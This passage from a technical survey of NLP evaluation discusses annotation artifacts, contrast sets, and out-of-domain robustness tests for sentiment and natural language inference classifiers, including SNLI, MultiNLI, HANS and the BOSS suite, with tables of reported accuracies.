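where n is the number of times a word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences under a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, or one third for SNLI. Because they test 28,000 words at once, they use a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times, 45% of them under one label, has a z of only 2.5. One that occurs 10,000 times, 36% of them under one label, has a z of 5.7 and counts as an artifact. The test therefore finds common words with a slight leaning as well as obvious cases like "nobody". In SNLI, "for" and "to" lean towards neutral, and "there" and "near" towards entailment.

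Classifiers learn these associations between words and labels. The researchers gave a model trained on SNLI single words as input. On average, the model assigned a label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher when given the 50 words with the highest z for that label than when given the 50 with the lowest. However, one-word inputs are unnatural, and the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

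The theory also implies that editing removes an artifact only if edits reverse the label half the time. Suppose 80% of the reviews containing "horror" are negative, and editors leave the word in place. If they always reverse the label, 80% of the edited "horror" reviews will be positive, and the artifact will be as strong as before. If they reverse the label half the time, the share will be 50%. In general, if a share p of the examples containing a word have a given label before editing, the share afterwards is s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p, where s is the probability that an edit reverses the label. For a biased word, this equals one half only if s is one half. The calculation assumes that the chance of reversing the label does not depend on which words the editor changes. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues concede that human editors cannot meet this assumption, and they treat the result as a guideline.

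They checked this on two of the contrast sets from 2020. In BoolQ, 43% of the edits involving the median word reversed the answer, and hardly any word in the edited questions was a significant clue to the answer. The IMDb editors always reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals.

This is consistent with the argument for training on revisions, because the condition applies only to the edited examples. In a dataset that combines originals and revisions in equal numbers, 80% and 20% average out to 50%. The percentages balance only for words editors leave in place. Words they insert, such as "great" in positive reviews and "no" in contradictions, can still predict the label in the combined data.

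### Objections to the standard

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the standard treats very different correlations alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive review. Diners elsewhere may dislike pizza, but few people anywhere call bad food amazing. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the label unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. He uses a small artificial grammar to show that all words are uninformative only if reviewers like every topic equally and negate exactly half of their statements. Real language almost never meets such conditions, so deciding which correlations are dangerous requires knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that the label depends on many features that researchers call spurious, so a classifier should not ignore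 them.

A further objection is that balancing single words is not enough. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, describe a four-phrase dataset in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs equally often under both labels, yet a classifier can memorise the word pairs and then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Dataset creators could balance pairs too, then triples, but if they balanced every combination there would be nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that readers need default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, because texts leave much unsaid.

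Contrast sets and out-of-domain tests can detect different weaknesses in a classifier. A classifier that always treats "amazing" as praise will be right about most reviews that use the word, whether they are of films, restaurants or toasters, so an out-of-domain test may not reveal the problem. But it will misclassify a review in a contrast set if an editor has changed "amazing" to "far from amazing". Another classifier may handle such edits well and still do badly in a new domain because it has never seen the vocabulary.

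### Edits written by programs

Early programs for reversing sentiment produced poor training data. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues tried four of them. BERT scored between 61.8% and 78.4% on Amazon reviews when trained with the programs' edits, compared with 80.0% when trained on the originals alone. Fan and colleagues tested two other sets of automatic edits. Both lowered RoBERTa's average out-of-domain accuracy, from 90.3% to 81.6% with one set and 83.8% with the other.

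*NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that training with edits written by a language model gave higher accuracy on most out-of-domain sentiment tests than training with edits written by crowd workers. The model's edits were looser than the crowd workers' minimal ones, so the result fits the view that variety matters more than keeping each edit small.

Adding too many edited examples can lower accuracy in new domains. In *CREST* (2023), model-written edits of IMDb reviews improved accuracy on every out-of-domain test when they made up 4% of the dataset, and helped more than human edits did. At 85%, out-of-domain accuracy began to fall, though it recovered somewhat when every training review had an edited version.

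### Recognising edited text

BERT can tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, which matters for both training and testing. Recognising a revision does not by itself reveal the label, since half the revisions are positive. But a classifier could combine that information with words the revision left unchanged, treating "horror" as a sign of a negative review in an original and of a positive review in a revision. After training on both kinds of review, it could then do well on both without having learned to ignore the genre. A support vector machine that Kaushik and colleagues trained only on revised reviews did learn patterns specific to them, scoring 91.2% on other revised reviews and 58.3% on originals.

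A high score on a contrast set is therefore weaker evidence when the classifier has trained on edits by the same people or the same program. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, training on human edits gave the best accuracy on human-edited tests, but usually not in new domains. A classifier trained only on originals may make some errors because the wording is unfamiliar, not because it fails to notice what changed. This is less of a concern for SNLI, where BERT could barely distinguish revised pairs from originals. Editors can also reduce the problem by including edits that keep the label, as the BoolQ editors did, because signs of editing then no longer imply that the label has changed.

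## Out-of-domain tests for sentiment

How much accuracy a sentiment classifier loses in a new domain depends on the classifier, the datasets, and how the researchers matched the labels. Pretrained models often lose only a few points when moving from one kind of review to another, but they can lose more than 40 on tweets or on sentences selected to be difficult.

### Building a cross-dataset test

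Researchers train a classifier on one dataset, the source, and test it on one or more others, the targets. Some split a single large collection by information attached to each text, such as the product category or the reviewer. This keeps the labelling method constant, so mainly the texts differ. Others use datasets that were collected separately, which can differ more in style and subject, but their labels may also mean different things.

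The labels then need a common scale, because IMDb has two labels, Amazon and Yelp have ratings of one to five stars, and SST has a score between 0 and 1 for each sentence. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, converted such datasets to three labels where they could. They labeled Amazon and Yelp reviews with one, three or five stars as negative, neutral and positive, and dropped those with two or four. They divided the SST scores into five equal ranges and dropped the second and fourth. They kept IMDb's two labels.

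Dropping two- and four-star reviews makes a test easier, because many of them lie close to the border between two labels. Labels with the same name can also mean different things in different datasets. A three-star review often mixes praise with complaints, while a neutral tweet may contain no opinion at all, for example if it only announces the time of a concert. A classifier that learned "neutral" from product reviews may never have seen a text like that.

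Using only positive and negative texts avoids this problem but excludes a lot of what people write. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) takes this approach, with SST-2, the two-label version of SST, as its source and tweets, customer reviews, Yelp reviews and financial news as its targets. The meaning of the labels can still shift, since a positive sentence in financial news tends to report good results rather than express the writer's approval.

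Finally, the researchers run the trained classifier on the targets without training it further. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) describes a strict version of this step. The researchers applied classifiers trained on SST-2 or on tweets to 20,000 Amazon reviews, half positive and half negative. They left the instructions, the settings and the rule for turning scores into labels unchanged, and compared the predictions with the correct labels only once all of them were final. Tuning any of these on the Amazon labels would have made the reviews part of the training data.

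### Transfers between product categories

*Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007) introduced an early and widely used test of this kind. It consists of Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews per category. People praise a book as "well-written" and a camera as "reliable", so a classifier trained on one category may not recognise praise in another. Labelling enough reviews for every product category would be impractical.

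Blitzer and colleagues wanted both to test classifiers on new categories and to adapt them to those categories. Their method starts from words that mean the same in both categories, such as "good" and "terrible", and uses unlabelled reviews to find other words that tend to occur with them. If "well-written" occurs with "good" in book reviews and "reliable" occurs with it in electronics reviews, the classifier can treat the two alike. The method requires a sample of text from the new category, so the results don't show how a classifier would perform on a domain that nobody had anticipated.

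Researchers still use these four categories, often training on three and testing on the fourth. Some still give the classifier unlabeled texts from the target category, as *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) does for some of its methods. *Learning Beyond Domains* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the target out of training entirely and compared ten methods. Its own method had the highest average accuracy, at 92.0%, and seven of the others averaged between 90.9% and 91.9%. If it tested on all 2,000 reviews in a category, the 95% margin on each category's score would be about ±1.2 points, as large as the whole spread between these eight methods. The test is now of little use for ranking good methods.

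### Film reviews, restaurants and clothing

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to know how classifiers cope with a new domain when they have had no chance to adapt to it. In one test they trained classifiers on the critics' sentences in SST-2 and tested them on the public's full-length reviews in IMDb, then swapped the two datasets. The following table shows the accuracy of five of their ten classifiers:

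| Classifier | Trained on SST-2: SST-2 | Trained on SST-2: IMDb | Trained on IMDb: IMDb | Trained on IMDb: SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 78.3 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 87.5 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 63.7 |
| ConvNet with GloVe | 84.8 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 80.0 |
| BERT Base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |

The bag-of-words model ignores word order. The LSTM processes a text one word at a time, and the ConvNet processes short runs of neighbouring words. Both start from word2vec or GloVe, which are ready-made lists of numbers that represent the meanings of individual words. BERT and RoBERTa are transformers, a type of neural network, and are pretrained on whole passages of text before anyone trains them for a task.

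With IMDb as the training data, the LSTM scored only 1.9 points below BERT on IMDb but 23.9 points below it on SST-2. Two other models, which used LSTMs and ConvNets, scored about 91% on IMDb and lost around 11 points on SST-2, compared with about four for BERT.

The advantage of pretraining was less clear in the other direction, from SST-2 to IMDb. The ConvNet in the table lost 3.8 points of accuracy, less than BERT Base (4.4) or BERT Large (5.3). Both BERT models were still more accurate than the ConvNet on IMDb, but only because they had been more accurate on SST-2. RoBERTa lost 2.8 points, the least of all ten classifiers.

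Hendrycks and colleagues also divided Yelp reviews by cuisine into American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese. When they trained a classifier on one cuisine and tested it on another, the pretrained models' accuracy changed by −2.8 to +2.6 points, while some older models lost up to 9.9 points. All but one of the published Yelp scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each test set had 500 reviews. In that case, the margin of error on a score of 91% is ±2.5 points, so most of the pretrained models' gains and losses could be due to chance.

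The Amazon test used five categories of clothing and two of entertainment, and BERT Base predicted each review's star rating. Its accuracy dropped little when it was trained on men's, women's or baby clothing and tested on another of the three, but fell sharply when it was trained on baby clothing and tested on music. Music reviews share little vocabulary with clothing reviews, whereas diners probably praise Chinese and Italian restaurants in similar words.

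It is not clear why pretraining helps. Model size alone doesn't explain it, since BERT Large lost at least as much accuracy as BERT Base in both film tests. The amount of text can't fully explain it either, because GloVe learned from roughly 840 billion words and word fragments and BERT from only about 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the variety of the text matters, and point out that RoBERTa, which lost the least in both film tests, learned from more data than BERT. They also suggest that the training method may matter.

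### How the BOSS suite selects its datasets

Yuan and colleagues argue that most researchers chose datasets by popularity, and so often tested on targets that were too easy or too similar to the source. They devised a selection procedure and used it to build BOSS, a suite of 20 datasets for five tasks, including entailment. Each task has one source and three targets.

The search for sentiment datasets covered three online collections and excluded datasets released before 2010, on the grounds that pretrained models had largely solved them. This rules out the reviews that Blitzer and colleagues collected. The seven remaining candidates were Amazon, Yelp, IMDb, SST, DSC (Amazon reviews with only two labels), SemEval (tweets) and DynaSent (sentences that were hard for existing sentiment models).

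Yuan and colleagues needed a large and varied source dataset, so that a classifier could learn the task and not just the patterns of one kind of text. They ruled out IMDb and DSC because a classifier trained on them could not learn the label "neutral", and SST and SemEval because they had fewer than 10,000 training examples per label. Of the remaining datasets, they chose Amazon, which covers 29 product categories.

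They then measured how similar the datasets were. A language model called SimCSE turned every text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they averaged the vectors in each dataset. If μ(A) and μ(B) are the averages for datasets A and B, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, multiplied by 100:

similarity = 100 × μ(A)·μ(B) / (‖μ(A)‖ ‖μ(B)‖).

Identical averages would score 100. The procedure discards candidates that are very similar to the source and allows at most one dataset from each type of text, such as film reviews or tweets.

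In the last step, Yuan and colleagues trained T5-large, a pretrained language model, on the Amazon reviews and tested it on every candidate. They preferred the candidates where its accuracy fell furthest. They therefore chose SST over IMDb for film reviews, and the final targets were SST, SemEval and DynaSent.

| Test set | Labels | Average length | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy of T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
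| Amazon (in-distribution) | 3 | 55 | 100 | 90.9 |
| DSC | 2 | 130 | 86.0 | 95.6 |
| IMDb | 2 | 229 | 36.7 | 92.7 |
| Yelp | 3 | 132 | 49.2 | 89.3 |
| SST | 3 | 19 | 33.7 | 75.2 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 3 | 20 | 24.7 | 49.9 |
| DynaSent | 3 | 14 | 57.3 | 47.4 |

### Reading the BOSS scores

T5-large was more accurate on DSC and IMDb than on the Amazon test set, which comes from its own domain. This may be because DSC and IMDb are the two datasets without neutral texts, which makes them easier. A classifier that correctly labels 95% of positive and negative reviews and 80% of neutral ones would score 90% on a test with equal numbers of all three, and 95% if the neutral reviews were removed. Random guessing would score 33% on the first test and 50% on the second.

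The neutral label may also explain part of the drop on SST. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained RoBERTa on IMDb, it labelled 91.0% of SST-2, which has no neutral label, correctly. T5-large scored 75.2% on SST with three labels. The two studies used different models and training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

DynaSent's low score has more to do with how it was made than with its subject. Its first sentences were chosen from existing datasets because models found them difficult, and people then wrote new ones while trying to fool a model they had at hand. DynaSent and Yelp are the most similar of the 21 pairs among the seven datasets, at 89.0, yet the same classifier scored 89.3% on Yelp and 47.4% on DynaSent. DynaSent's texts are also about a tenth as long as Yelp's, which gives a classifier fewer clues. The three targets with the lowest scores all average 20 words or less,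 and the other three all average at least 130, so the effect of length is hard to separate from that of the domain.

Yuan and colleagues deliberately chose targets with large performance drops, so that the suite would remain useful as models improved. T5-large averaged 57.5% on the three targets they kept, 33 points below its score on Amazon, and 92.5% on the three they left out, slightly above its Amazon score. Its average drop over all six was about 16 points. Choosing hard targets makes sense for comparing training methods, but it guarantees large drops, so the 33-point figure is not an estimate of what a classifier loses in a typical new domain.

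Researchers have long used SST and IMDb as a pair of different domains, but their similarity score is 84.6, the third highest of the 21. By this measure, the shift between them is mild, yet the LSTM lost 26 points between the two datasets. Averaging SimCSE vectors seems to capture subject matter much better than style, since IMDb reviews are about twelve times as long as SST sentences and the score hardly reflects this.

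Yuan and colleagues tested five training methods that other researchers had proposed for improving robustness, and found that they did little to improve BOSS scores. The best results were 47.9% on DynaSent and 76.8% on SST, barely above ordinary fine-tuning. One method raised accuracy on tweets to 55.0% but lowered it on Amazon from 90.9% to 50.7%. Prompted language models did much better on tweets and DynaSent.

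### Rewriting texts in the style of the source

Song, Ojo and Curry (2026), in *Improving OOD Robustness via Background-Aware Test-Time-Augmentation*, repeated the BOSS sentiment test with three classifiers fine-tuned on Amazon reviews:

| Classifier | Amazon | SST | DynaSent | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 90.1 | 76.1 | 47.7 | 50.1 |
| BERT | 90.4 | 68.5 | 42.7 | 45.0 |
| Llama-2 | 97.2 | 74.2 | 42.7 | 39.2 |

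Llama-2, a much larger language model from 2023, scored about seven points higher than the others on Amazon reviews but lower than T5 on every target. On tweets, its accuracy was only six points above random guessing.

Song and colleagues believe that much of the loss comes from differences in style, so they had a small language model rewrite each test text four times in the style of an Amazon review while keeping its sentiment. They then combined the classifier's predictions for the original and the four rewrites into one. With Qwen-2.5-7B as the rewriter, average accuracy across the three classifiers rose from 72.9% to 74.8% on SST, from 44.4% to 51.5% on DynaSent, and from 44.8% to 48.8% on tweets.

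These gains recover only about 9% to 15% of the accuracy that the classifiers had lost relative to Amazon. If style were the main cause of the loss and the rewriting had removed it, accuracy should have recovered much further. But Song and colleagues found that the small models sometimes left the style almost unchanged or altered the meaning, so the experiment gives only weak evidence about how much style contributes. Some of the gain may even have another cause, since rewriting a subtle sentence with a language model may make its sentiment plainer.

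### Two-label tests on reviews and tweets

A test with the same two labels everywhere removes the complication of neutral texts. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on 10,000 texts from each of four sources and tested every classifier on all four. They report F1, which is usually close to accuracy when a test has equal numbers of two labels. RoBERTa's scores, averaged over eight training runs and expressed as percentages, were:

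| Trained on | IMDb | Amazon | Hotel reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 93.3 | 93.8 | 82.9 | 62.2 |
| Amazon | 90.9 | 95.4 | 90.5 | 71.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 74.9 | 87.3 | 96.7 | 70.9 |
| Tweets | 81.9 | 89.0 | 88.1 | 85.6 |

Tweets were again the hardest target, so the low scores on tweets in BOSS can't be due only to the neutral label. Even the classifier trained on tweets scored only 85.6 on them, so some of the drop would occur without a change of domain. Training on one kind of review doesn't always transfer well to another. A classifier trained on hotel reviews did worse on IMDb than one trained on tweets.

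Amazon was the best outside source for all three other targets. This supports the preference in BOSS for varied training data, although the Amazon reviews may also have helped for other reasons, such as being longer than tweets but shorter than film reviews.

Harkare and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa relies more on domain-specific shortcuts than BERT, because it scored higher in-distribution but dropped more on tweets, by an average of 27.1 points compared with 24.0. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that RoBERTa is more robust, but RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on eight of the twelve transfers to a new domain. On tweets it averaged only 1.8 points less than BERT, and the rest of the difference in the drops comes from its higher in-distribution scores. So a classifier can have a larger drop and still be the better choice for most new domains.

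They also trained classifiers on three sources at once and tested them on the fourth, using five methods meant to improve transfer. Their own method discourages the classifier from depending heavily on a few words. On tweets, the five methods scored between 68.8 and 70.7, slightly below ordinary RoBERTa trained on Amazon alone. They report no result for ordinary RoBERTa trained on the same three sources, so the study can't show whether the methods improved on plain fine-tuning.

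Harkare and colleagues rank the methods by the absolute difference between their source and target scores, with smaller differences counting as better. This measure penalizes a method for scoring higher on the target than on its sources. With Amazon as the target, their method scored 91.4 on its sources and 93.5 on Amazon, and this 2.1-point improvement counts against it.

Invariant risk minimisation, one of the five methods, favours features that predict the label equally well in every source. Its results can depend heavily on tuning. It failed completely with the first settings Harkare and colleagues tried, but scored about as well as the other methods after they changed the settings. It averaged only 57.9% in the four-category comparison by Li, Wang and colleagues, which may also reflect poor settings more than a flaw in the idea.

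### Reviewers as domains

Even within one website, a classifier can be less accurate on some writers than on others. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports results on Amazon-WILDS, a dataset that treats each reviewer as a separate domain. A classifier trained on the pooled reviews had an average accuracy of 72.1%, but its accuracy was only 53.3% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile of accuracy.

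The task is difficult partly because reviewers use the rating scale differently. One person gives five stars to anything that works, while another gives four to a product with no faults, so the same words can have different correct labels, and a classifier that sees only the text can't get both right. Giving the classifier information about each reviewer raised the two scores to 73.2% and 54.7%, a gain of just over one point in each.

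## Out-of-domain tests for entailment

Entailment classifiers lose almost no accuracy on texts from a new genre when crowd workers wrote the test pairs in the same way as the training pairs. They lose far more on datasets built with another method or to test another kind of inference. Some of this larger loss may come from the labels, because what counts as a contradiction varies between datasets.

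### The ten genres of MultiNLI

SNLI's premises all describe photographs, so they rarely express beliefs, plans or obligations. Modal verbs such as "should" occur in fewer than 1% of its pairs. Williams and colleagues built MultiNLI to cover more of the language, and modal verbs occur in 28% of its pairs. They also kept five of its ten genres out of the training data to measure how well classifiers handle unfamiliar kinds of text.

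The training genres are fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine Slate, telephone conversations and travel guides. The withheld genres are face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, the official report on the 11 September 2001 attacks, non-fiction books from Oxford University Press, and short pieces on linguistics from the archives of Verbatim. The matched test set covers the training genres, and the mismatched test set covers the withheld ones. Each set has 10,000 pairs, 2,000 per genre.

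Williams and colleagues trained three neural networks. The best, ESIM, scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched set. The gaps for the other two were 0.3 points and zero. With 10,000 pairs per set, the margin of error on each score is about ±0.9 points, so these gaps could easily be due to chance.

Accuracy varied much more between individual genres. ESIM scored 67.9% on Slate, a genre in its training data, but 74.7% on the fundraising letters, which it was not trained on. A genre's difficulty affected accuracy more than whether the network had been trained on it.

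Williams and colleagues also trained their simplest network on one genre at a time. After training on telephone conversations, it scored 63% on face-to-face conversations, nearly a percentage point higher than on telephone conversations. A version trained on a similar number of SNLI pairs did worse on every MultiNLI genre than a version trained on any single MultiNLI genre. Accuracy therefore dropped more between photo captions and MultiNLI than between genres within MultiNLI.

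### Why the gap between genres is small

One group of 387 crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres, three per premise as in SNLI. The artifacts in their hypotheses carry over from one genre to another, as the fastText baseline's nearly equal scores showed, so a classifier that relies on these artifacts will do about equally well on both test sets.

Williams and colleagues wrote five similar versions of the instructions, each adapted to one or more genres. The letters and the 11 September report had versions that no training genre used, while the other three withheld genres each shared a version with a training genre. ESIM averaged 73.3% on the letters and the report and 71.6% on the other three, which suggests that the exact wording of the instructions didn't matter much.

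Artifacts also carry over from SNLI to MultiNLI. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, trained a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI and tested it on other datasets. It scored 43.7% on MultiNLI's matched set and 44.2% on its mismatched set, about ten points better than guessing.

On SICK, a dataset of about 10,000 sentence pairs, the same classifier scored 34.3%, about the same as guessing. SICK's sentences come mostly from descriptions of photographs and videos, so its subject matter is close to SNLI's. But its creators generated the pairs automatically instead of asking workers to write a hypothesis for each label. The artifacts that had persisted when the subject changed therefore disappeared when the method of creating pairs changed.

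Artifacts may not be the main reason classifiers succeed on the mismatched set. ESIM scored almost 20 points higher than the hypothesis-only baselines, so it must have used the premise, and some of what it learned about comparing sentences may apply to any genre. Both this skill and shared artifacts keep the mismatched score high, so the score can't separate their effects. Yuan and colleagues left the mismatched set out of their tests because they considered it too similar to the matched set.

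### Transfer between SNLI, MultiNLI and SICK

Separately built datasets give a harder test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on SNLI or MultiNLI and tested them on both datasets and on SICK. The accuracies of ESIM and BERT were:

| Model | Trained on | SNLI | MultiNLI (matched) | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
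| ESIM | SNLI | 88.0 | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| ESIM | MultiNLI | 66.4 | 76.8 | 47.9 |
| BERT | SNLI | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 80.4 | 84.0 | 55.0 |

BERT's accuracy fell by 14.9 points when it was trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI, but by only 3.6 points in the other direction. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take this as a sign that training on several genres helps. However, SNLI is also the easier dataset, which hides part of the loss when a classifier trained on MultiNLI is tested on it.

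A fairer comparison is with a classifier trained on the target dataset. BERT scored 8.5 points lower on MultiNLI when trained on SNLI instead of MultiNLI, and 10.0 points lower on SNLI when trained on MultiNLI instead of SNLI. By this measure, training on MultiNLI transferred no better than training on SNLI. The corresponding gaps for ESIM were 17.6 and 21.6 points, so pretraining roughly halved the drop from switching datasets.

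Pretraining helped much less on SICK. Both BERT classifiers scored about the same as a program that always answers "neutral", which is the correct label for about 57% of SICK's pairs. Training BERT on the more than 940,000 pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI combined raised its score to only 59.1%.

### Larger collections of test sets

Results on a single out-of-domain dataset may reflect its peculiarities, so Zhang and colleagues trained nine neural models on SNLI and tested them on 14 other datasets. BERT averaged 62.2% on these, compared with 90.6% on SNLI, and the other eight models averaged between 49.0% and 56.0%. Three of the eight did worse than a random forest, an older type of classifier, which used 19 simple measures of how similar the two sentences were. The random forest scored only 54.0% on SNLI but 53.2% on the other datasets.

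BERT's average hides a wide range:

| Test set | BERT | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| Add-1 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| MultiNLI (mismatched) | 73.9 | 31.8 |
| RTE | 70.8 | 49.3 |
| SICK | 56.4 | 56.8 |
| WNLI | 51.9 | 48.7 |
| JOCI | 48.8 | 58.4 |

BERT scored below 60% on seven of the 14 sets. Its best score was on Add-1, but answering "not entailed" every time scores just as well there, because the hypotheses add one adjective to the premise and usually do not follow from it.

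Some of the sets also test abilities that training on SNLI does little to develop. In WNLI, for example, each premise contains an ambiguous pronoun, and the hypothesis replaces it with one of the people or things it might refer to. A classifier that doesn't rely on artifacts can still fail to work out what the pronoun refers to.

Zhang and colleagues also tried five training methods that discourage the use of artifacts. Their baseline, an LSTM network, scored 79.6% on SNLI and averaged 49.4% on the other sets. The best method trains the network to concentrate on what a hypothesis-only classifier cannot predict. It raised the average to 52.7% but lowered the SNLI score to 71.3%.

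This is a gain of 3.3 points, and the original gap was about 30. Either the methods remove only part of the reliance on artifacts, or much of the gap has other causes. Zhang and colleagues used labelled examples from the target datasets to choose each method's settings, so the gain might be smaller on an unseen dataset.

In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did a similar study with newer models. They added test data from other sources to GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks. For entailment, they fine-tuned models on MultiNLI and averaged each model's accuracy on SNLI, SICK and MultiNLI's mismatched set. XLNet-large had the highest average, 77.6%, compared with its 89.5% on MultiNLI's matched set.

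Most of this average loss of 12 points probably came from SICK. Suppose XLNet-large lost almost nothing on the other two test sets, scoring about 89% on the mismatched set and 87% on SNLI, which would be typical of a model this accurate. If the three sets count equally, its score on SICK must have been about 57%, no better than BERT's four years earlier.

### The word-overlap shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced the HANS challenge set in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* because they suspected that classifiers label a hypothesis as entailed if all its words occur in the premise. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A classifier can get this right by checking that "actor", "paid" and "judge" all occur in the premise. If the premise becomes "The actor was paid by the judge", the hypothesis no longer follows, but this check still gives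 the answer "entailment" because the words are the same.

HANS has 30,000 pairs, which McCoy and colleagues generated from 30 templates. In half of them the shortcut gives the correct answer and in the other half it does not. The set covers the general shortcut and two narrower versions of it. BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, had the following accuracies:

| Shortcut: assume entailment if the hypothesis is… | Example where it fails | Entailed pairs | Other pairs |
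|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 95 | 16 |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" | 99 | 4 |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" | 98 | 16 |

Guessing would score 50% in every cell. The two columns show that BERT nearly always answered "entailment", which gave it an overall accuracy of about 55%. It misclassified every pair in which the subject and object were swapped. HANS scores vary between training runs of the same model, so the contrast between the columns is more informative than the exact figures.

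The same classifier scored 84% on MultiNLI, where the shortcut rarely causes errors. Among the 393,000 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis and entails it, and only 261 in which the premise contains every word but does not entail the hypothesis. If the test set has a similar mix, a classifier that got every pair of the second kind wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A classifier may also learn little from the 261 exceptions, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. It could learn a separate rule about negation and keep the shortcut.

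McCoy and colleagues suggest that such exceptions are scarce because of how crowd workers write hypotheses, not because of any one genre. If so, the mismatched test set would not reveal the shortcut either.

People find HANS harder than MultiNLI. Crowd workers labelled 76% of a HANS sample correctly, compared with 92% for MultiNLI in an earlier study, while three linguists labelled 97% correctly. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and other pairs (77%), so, unlike BERT, they were evidently not following the shortcut.

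BERT's failure seems to come more from its training data than from an inability to process word order. Other research had found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some knowledge of sentence structure. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs from the HANS templates to BERT's training data, BERT scored 100% on HANS, to the nearest percentage point, and did no worse on MultiNLI.

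The improvement could come from memorising the templates, so BERT was also tested on comparisons, which HANS does not contain. In these pairs, the two things compared swap places between the premise and the hypothesis. On short pairs where the hypothesis does not follow, accuracy rose from 28% to 73%, but on long ones it rose only from 26% to 33%. BERT had learned something more general than the templates, though it did not apply it reliably.

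Some later models relied less on the shortcut, even without such additions. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large on RTE, a small dataset from a series of annual entailment competitions, and reported an average of 81.5% across HANS and SciTail, a set of science questions. If the average weights the two sets equally, T5-large scored at least 63% on HANS, since it could have scored at most 100% on SciTail. Always answering "entailment" would have scored 50% on HANS.

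### The BOSS targets

For the entailment part of BOSS, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large on MultiNLI and tested it on seven other datasets. They also measured how similar each dataset's premises were to MultiNLI's, using the same method as for sentiment:

| Test set | Premises | Labels | Similarity to MultiNLI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (matched) | Five genres | 3 | 100 | 89.4 |
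| SNLI | Photo captions | 3 | 47.4 | 87.3 |
| BioNLI | Biomedical abstracts | 2 | 2.3 | 77.6 |
| DocNLI | News and Wikipedia | 2 | 34.9 | 75.7 |
| CB | News, fiction and conversation | 3 | 68.1 | 63.4 |
| WANLI | Text by GPT-3 | 3 | 85.2 | 63.3 |
| ContractNLI | Whole contracts | 3 | 3.6 | 37.1 |
| ANLI | Mostly Wikipedia | 3 | 16.3 | 36.2 |

Yuan and colleagues chose ANLI, ContractNLI and WANLI as the three targets, partly because accuracy fell so far on them. T5-large averaged 45.5% on these three and 76.0% on the four other datasets they tested but left out, although two of those four have only two labels, which makes them easier. As with sentiment, the average drop on BOSS is larger than the drop a classifier would show on a typical new dataset.

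Similarity of subject matter predicts accuracy poorly here. WANLI's premises are the most similar to MultiNLI's, yet T5-large scored 24 points lower on WANLI than on SNLI. GPT-3 generated the WANLI pairs to reproduce patterns that are difficult in MultiNLI, so WANLI differs from MultiNLI more in its mix of inferences than in its topics.

For ANLI, people wrote hypotheses that would fool a model. T5-large scored only three points better than guessing on it. This score measures performance on pairs that people selected for difficulty, so it doesn't show how well the model handles ordinary sentences about the topics in Wikipedia.

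ContractNLI changes the form of the task because each premise is an entire contract, averaging about 1,700 words compared with 19 in MultiNLI. The classifier has to find the relevant clause before comparing it with the hypothesis, and it can't learn to search a long document from MultiNLI. Two models without training on MultiNLI both scored 46.29% on ContractNLI, presumably because each predicted the same label for every example. T5-large scored lower, at 37.1%.

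T5-3B, which has about four times as many parameters as T5-large, did better on all three targets, scoring 46.0% on ANLI, 44.6% on ContractNLI and 65.2% on WANLI. It scored only 1.2 points higher than T5-large on MultiNLI, so its ten-point gain on ANLI would have been hard to predict from the in-distribution test.

### Neutral or contradiction?

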